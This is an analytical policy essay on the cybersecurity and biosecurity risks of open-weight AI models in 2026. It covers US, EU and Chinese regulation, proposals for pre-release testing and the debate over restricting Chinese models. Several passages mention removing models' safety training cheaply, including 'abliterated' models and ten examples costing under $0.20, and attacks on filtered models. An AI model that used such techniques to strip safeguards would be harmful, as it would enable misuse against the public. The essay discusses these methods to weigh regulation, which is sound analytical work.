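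In biology, even a much longer lag than the four months that Epoch AI found in general capability wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can begin work on a vaccine against a particular engineered virus until they know what the virus is. Defenders can use the months before an open model appears only for measures that work against many threats, such as cleaner indoor air, and some of those take years to put in place.

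Defenders without access to the strongest closed models start late, however long the lag is. They know a danger is coming but can't examine their own systems with the model that poses it. SC Media also mentions a US export control directive, since lifted, that sought to restrict access to the latest versions of Mythos. A company outside the United States could therefore lose its head start because of a government it has no say in. The open-weight release can both help and endanger such defenders, because they and attackers first get the tool at the same time.

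### Whether the warnings have outrun the harm

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has made a serious argument that these worries are excessive. In October 2026, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, he argued that it had crossed the threshold that made people fear Mythos and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights in April would have led to more incidents, but no catastrophe.

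In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) lists the warnings he had in mind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had written that the fallout from wider access "could be severe". Critics told Lambert that most people in AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. The two quotations partly support Lambert, though Anthropic's "could be" is a much weaker claim than Wiblin's.

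The best technical evidence for his side came in April, before any open model had matched Mythos. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE gave eight models the pieces of code in which Mythos had found its showcase flaws, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. All eight found a serious memory bug in the FreeBSD operating system, including a version of gpt-oss that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time. If cheap models already had these skills, so did attackers, yet the disaster hadn't come.

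But Fort's models had a large advantage because they were given the relevant code, while Mythos had to find it in a whole operating system. None of them proposed Mythos's method of splitting the attack across 15 network requests, although Fort says they found other methods that would work. The results were also inconsistent. One model that caught the FreeBSD bug declared another vulnerable piece of code safe. AISLE sells AI-assisted bug hunting, so it benefits if people believe the work doesn't require Mythos.

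Lambert makes a better argument, which is that causing harm takes more than an exploit. To use the Firefox attack, a criminal has to build a website, get people with the right version of Firefox to visit it, and profit from the stolen files before anyone notices. Each step can fail, and several require skills that a model that writes exploits doesn't supply.

Lambert was less confident by the end of the month. A large number of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, affecting the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab among others, led some people to speak of "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then paused withdrawals after a suspected theft. Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive overhaul of how companies maintain software. He saw reported strain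 on cyber incident responders as a sign that the system was working.

Black October is weak evidence for either side. A defender may have found a disclosed vulnerability first, and disclosures would be expected to rise if programmes like Glasswing were succeeding. Nobody has shown that open-weight models caused the thefts, and cryptocurrency exchanges suffered large thefts long before such models existed. The calm that Lambert saw in September isn't strong evidence either. Attackers who run a model privately leave few traces of which model they used, victims often take months to discover a breach, and a few weeks is less time than a typical organisation needs to install a patch.

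Lambert is probably right that the most alarming predictions about Mythos-level models were too strong, at least for the first two months. But the patching figures make it hard to say that defenders are keeping up. They were already falling behind in 2025, when few attackers had AI help this good, and the known flaws they left unpatched are still useful to anyone with GLM-5.3.

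## The dispute over restricting open models, and what governments have done

Governments that can't get defences installed faster could try to slow the spread of open models instead. In July 2026, US officials considered measures against Chinese open models, and American AI companies disagreed over the idea.

### From Kimi K3 to Amodei's reply

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July. Four days later, Axios reported that the Trump administration had explored ways to discourage US companies from using Chinese models without banning them outright. The options included procurement restrictions, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure, according to a summary of the Axios report in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may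 not supply without a licence.

The same week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had evidence Moonshot had improperly used US models to build K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that did this. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Kratsios's post stirred fears of a ban on open models.

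Dozens of companies answered on 24 July with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. Authorities in Beijing warned the same day that they would retaliate for US penalties on Chinese AI companies.

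The two sides agreed on several points. The signatories conceded that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", and Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both opposed a ban and wanted targeted legal action against companies that unlawfully extract abilities from closed models. They disagreed about whether openness itself makes AI safer, and Amodei wanted compulsory tests, which the signatories did not ask for. Writing in Tech Policy Press, a critic of the letter agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but saw no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce risk.

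### Whether openness makes AI safer

The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. Hugging Face's investigation in July partly supports this, but it shows the value of an unrestricted model more than the need for one as strong as the attacker's. The argument is most convincing for defenders whom closed developers have left out of their vetted programmes, and least convincing in biology, where countermeasures take years.

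They also argue that many independent researchers will find and fix flaws, as they have in open-source software. Public weights do make flaws easier to find. Irregular could run its own attack scenarios on GLM-5.3 because the weights were public, and the best methods for detecting backdoors need the weights too. But flaws in a model are harder to fix than bugs in source code. A programmer can see the faulty line, change it and send the change to everyone, whereas nobody can read a model's weights in that way.

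Their third claim is that a few closed providers create single points of failure. The best evidence for it is a restriction the US government placed on Anthropic. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The government later lifted the restriction, but Britain began assessing how much losing access to leading US models would harm it.

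A company that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would have kept working that day. Open weights protect users from losing access in this way, though not from flaws that every copy of a model shares.

### Amodei's three measures

Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Misuse by criminals and terrorists comes second in Anthropic's statement. He thinks a ban on business use would address neither, because the most dangerous state model might be secret and "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He proposes controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety testing, though only the testing deals directly with the decision to publish weights.

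Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build stronger models than the US because it makes too few advanced chips of its own. In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites an Epoch AI estimate that the US has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by two thirds each year, that five-to-one ratio alone would put China about a year and a half behind.

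Measured lags are mostly between three and eight months. The comparison is loose because national totals don't show what a single developer can use, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up much of the difference by other means. These include smuggling. Gomes reports that US prosecutors dismantled a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. Kratsios has also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Stricter enforcement could lengthen the lag for future models, which would help defenders everywhere. It would not affect GLM-5.3, and it would probably have less effect on successors that Z.ai builds by further post-training the same base model.

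Distillation is another way to catch up with less computing power. Anthropic has tried to make it harder by stopping users from extracting a model's reasoning by editing the conversation history, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). In April, a House committee approved a bill against foreign adversaries who extract key features of closed US models, according to *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Congress Docket, 2026). Distillation is hard to prove, since two models can answer alike because one copied the other or because both learned from the same public text. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios) reports a worry among supporters of openness that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict models whose developers never did it.

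Amodei wants the same testing rule for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He says tests should settle whether open models are riskier. Deciding what happens when a model fails is hard, because letting the developer release it anyway would make the test only a form of disclosure, while blocking it would mean the government decides model by model what people may release.

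The choice matters more for open models because a proper test has to assume that users will remove the model's refusals. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitoring and try again, but the developer of an open model might have to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Nobody has shown how to do that for hacking without damaging ordinary programming skill. A strict test could therefore amount to a ban on open models above a certain level of capability, even if its supporters oppose bans.

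### The objection to a testing agency

David Sacks, who had also opposed limits on American models after the Hugging Face attack, criticised the idea in August as "a DMV for AI", referring to the US state offices that license drivers and register cars. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Sacks argues that models would queue for approval and that the US would fall behind because China would not accept the same constraint. He also accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means using rules to shut out competitors who can't afford to comply.

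Government testing need not delay a release for long. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days, and a developer can run its own tests at the same time. But if the government added 30 days to every US release while Chinese developers released immediately, a four-month Chinese lag would shrink to three months. The US would lose a quarter of its lead, and defenders a quarter of their preparation time. That would be a real loss unless the tests found problems worth fixing or China adopted similar tests.

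Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them, and that China already has stricter rules than the US on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant comparison counters the charge that regulation ends competition, but not the charge about China, because the city's restaurants all follow the same code, while Moonshot would not have to follow American rules.

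Amodei answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that the rules Anthropic supports usually exempt companies with low revenue, small training budgets or less capable models. For open weights, some of these exemptions are riskier than others. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft House bill from June that would require independent audits every six months, but only for developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue threshold makes some sense for a closed service, because a small company usually has fewer users, but little sense for published weights, which anyone can copy regardless of the developer's revenue. An exemption based on measured capability would protect small developers with harmless models while still covering those that publish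 dangerous ones.

### Commercial interests

Closed developers stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open models, which compete with them on price. Anthropic opposes the ban that would have protected it most directly, but chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back its Chinese rivals. However, Axios reports that Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests of models every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules. OpenAI endorsed a milder version. Such tests would burden Anthropic too, though less than they would burden poorer companies.

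Two days before the letter, OpenAI, one of its signatories, had warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. The warning is compatible with the letter, because OpenAI's spokesperson had also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and had asked for a national framework to evaluate new models. OpenAI sells closed models and publishes some open ones, so it can gain from either outcome.

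The signatories have as much at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face distributes the files. Some use Chinese models themselves. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi, and that SpaceX bought the maker of Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. Given these interests, independent tests deserve more weight than anyone's general statements about openness.

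### Whether restriction would backfire

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the greater danger at present is government restricting open models and so deciding which kind of AI people may use. It adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. The institute cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90 per cent of closed models' capabilities. That figure supports its case that a ban would be costly, but it also means that attackers can download models nearly as capable as closed ones. Its main security example wrongly blames Claude for the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models carried out.

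A stronger version of the argument, made in an article in Just Security, is that most governments, universities and start-ups will never train a frontier model and will build on whatever open model they can get. If a ban stopped American developers from publishing open models, these users would move to Chinese ones, and no dangerous capability would disappear.

Gomes expects that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards unofficial tools, foreign cloud companies and providers outside Western rules. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs, so many countries would have to send their data abroad. Gomes has weaker evidence that people would move to unofficial tools. It comes from a survey in which 69 per cent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

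That survey found that people use public tools their employers have banned, but it doesn't show that they would also evade a ban on downloaded weights.

Some opponents of restriction want the US to publish better open models instead. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls on the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

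This would help ordinary users, who would get models that resist hijacking better than most Chinese ones. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can always choose the model with the weakest safeguards. The institute concedes that the releases would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese models and still safe enough to publish, and that the range of models that meet both conditions may be narrow.

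### Where each instrument takes hold

A government can only give orders to people it can find and punish. The available instruments differ mainly in who those people are.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Main weakness for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing before release | Developers within the government's reach | A foreign developer can publish without it |
| Export controls on weights | Whoever makes the file available abroad | They come too late for published files and don't touch misuse at home |
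| Export controls on chips | Chip makers, sellers and some cloud firms | They slow future models and leave existing ones alone |
| Duties on hosts and cloud firms | Companies that store or run models for others | Users can run a model on their own machines or go abroad |
| Liability | Companies with a known name and assets | Anonymous uploaders and criminals rarely pay |
| Bans on use | Businesses that obey the law | Attackers ignore them |

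Rules for developers are weak when several of them can build the same thing. Let *t*ᵢ be the date on which developer *i* would publish a model with some dangerous skill. The public gets that skill on the earliest of these dates,

*T* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ),

so stopping one developer moves *T* only to the next date in line. If Kimi K3.1 Pro turns out to be as good at building exploits as GLM-5.3, stopping Z.ai alone would have gained about nine weeks, the time between the two releases. That is longer than the 43 days a typical organisation takes to install an urgent patch, so even a leaky rule could be worth something. But no American rule could have stopped Z.ai.

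Export controls on weights would have to prevent publication, because people in any country can download published weights. Just Security explains that developers would have to check who each user was, which would end open access without addressing misuse inside the US. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that covered some closed weights but excluded published ones. The Trump administration dropped it that May. Controls work differently on a closed model, as the June order against Anthropic shows, because the developer can switch the model off for everyone.

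Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would mainly restrict what Americans could supply to the company. It might deter US businesses from using Kimi, but someone who downloads a copy from a third party isn't supplying anything to Moonshot.

Governments can more easily reach the companies that host open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act against misuse. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs its Chinese models only through approved US providers, so a duty on those providers would cover Airbnb's use. The largest models need costly servers that many attackers would have to rent, and a cloud firm could check customers' identities and investigate abuse whichever country the model came from. Some proposals in Washington go further and would make companies liable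 for hosting any Chinese model, according to Lawfare. Those proposals would punish a host for a model's origin even if the host monitored the model carefully.

Liability works best on companies that modify a model and sell the result. Gomes notes that the EU's revised product liability law can hold such companies responsible. This gives them a reason to test what they sell, but gives no such reason to someone who uploads an abliterated model (one altered to suppress refusals) for free.

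Gomes proposes building controls into chips. A chip could produce a signed record of its work for an inspector to check, and it could limit large jobs that lacked approval. These controls might reveal a large secret training run. They would be less effective against the most common threat from open weights, the removal of safeguards, because it takes so little computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than $0.20 were enough to undo a model's safety training. A limit low enough to catch that would also catch harmless work such as a student's homework. Chips already in use also lack these controls.

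### US law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and gives the director of the National Security Agency the power to designate models as "covered frontier models". Developers may volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

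Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. This does not change other laws, including the export law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

Officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but "state of the art" has no clear definition. The exemption covers all open-weight models, including those of Meta and Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, although headlines concentrated on Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework states it doesn't restrict open models after release. Officials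 told companies that the framework might later extend to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The exemption matters little for Chinese models, which CAISI can download and test without permission, but more for American open-weight developers, who could have volunteered for testing. Testing before release is most valuable for open-weight models because developers can't recall a flawed release, yet the framework leaves these models out.

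National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the voluntary approach, saying that a regulatory regime "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. Five Democratic senators asked for a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers objected that only a handful of companies took part in the discussions, and that the rules under discussion could entrench those companies.

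Congress is considering a bill to promote American open models. Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152) on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). A House subcommittee passed it on 1 September, but it still needed approval from the full committee, both chambers and the president. It would have the Commerce Department remove barriers to American open models and publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons. His office's summary, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), mentions no restriction on downloading or using any model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have also introduced the audit provisions of their June draft as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's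 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

CTB with Zhou Zhou found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. That month's order to remove DeepSeek's products applied only to civilian agencies. According to Hindustan Times, Reuters later learned that officials were considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Disclosure would inform customers and might embarrass some companies into switching, but it wouldn't deter attackers, who have no customers to inform.

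The order's least disputed provisions may do more to reduce the risks of open-weight models. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures help defend against attacks regardless of which model the attacker uses.

### The EU's open-source exemption

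The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. It exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from these requirements if the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. Exempt developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

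Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify as open-source if it requires a separate agreement from users above a certain size. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence has such a clause, so the model probably gets no exemption.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's security. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of that number is

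*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights in use for each token and *D* the number of training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model might have a trillion weights but use only 40 billion at a time. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. The Commission can designate such a model anyway, but it has to act first, and the weights may be public by then.

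These duties mostly do not apply to people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible as its developer only if the change is significant. The rough threshold is a third of the computation used in the original training. The strongest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, roughly 600 times too few to reach that threshold. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous changes often need the least computation.

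Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order is a serious threat to a closed service, but it can't remove copies of weights that people have already downloaded.

### China's rules

China regulates public AI services more strictly than the release of weights. Under interim measures from 2023, a company whose generative AI service can influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore cover Moonshot's Kimi service but don't appear to cover posting weights for download. The security requirements in a national standard in force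 since November 2025 are also written for generative AI services.

China appears to have no public rule that bars developers from publishing a model on the grounds that it is too capable at hacking or biology. Z.ai presented its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as its own decision. An ordinary commercial motive is enough to explain Alibaba's choice to sell Qwen4-Max Preview by subscription, though it could be the start of a wider move away from open weights.

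Chinese official rhetoric favours openness. *GT Voice*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accused the US of double standards for promoting its own open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. It also reported that open models handled 54 per cent of the tokens on one American platform on a day in late August, mainly because of Chinese models. If the Chinese government values this success, it has a reason to avoid strict limits on release.

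### Prospects for testing across borders

Amodei says testing has to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation to prevent biological weapons may be possible because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. But he also wants to deny China advanced chips, and Beijing could reasonably question why it should cooperate on testing while being denied them. An agreement limited to biology would have the best chance, because neither side would have to give up a commercial or military advantage.

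According to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites, the US and China together hold about 90 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, so an agreement between them would cover most developers who could train a frontier model. Mistral, in France, is already subject to EU law.

Gomes suggests an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors can detect missing nuclear material by counting it, but that method wouldn't reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays in place. Open weights do make some agreements easier to verify. If two governments agree that developers must share test results before publication, both can see when someone publishes a model without sharing them, and each can download the model and check the results. Neither can do that with a model that the other's military keeps secret.

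US and British institutes already test Chinese models, but mostly after release. An agreement would change what people can download only if Chinese developers handed over weights before release, or let a Chinese institute run tests that foreigners could trust. A common waiting period between notice and publication would be easier to arrange. Thirty days would lengthen a lag of four to seven months by 14 to 25 per cent, and no developer would lose its place to a rival because the wait would apply to every developer in both countries.
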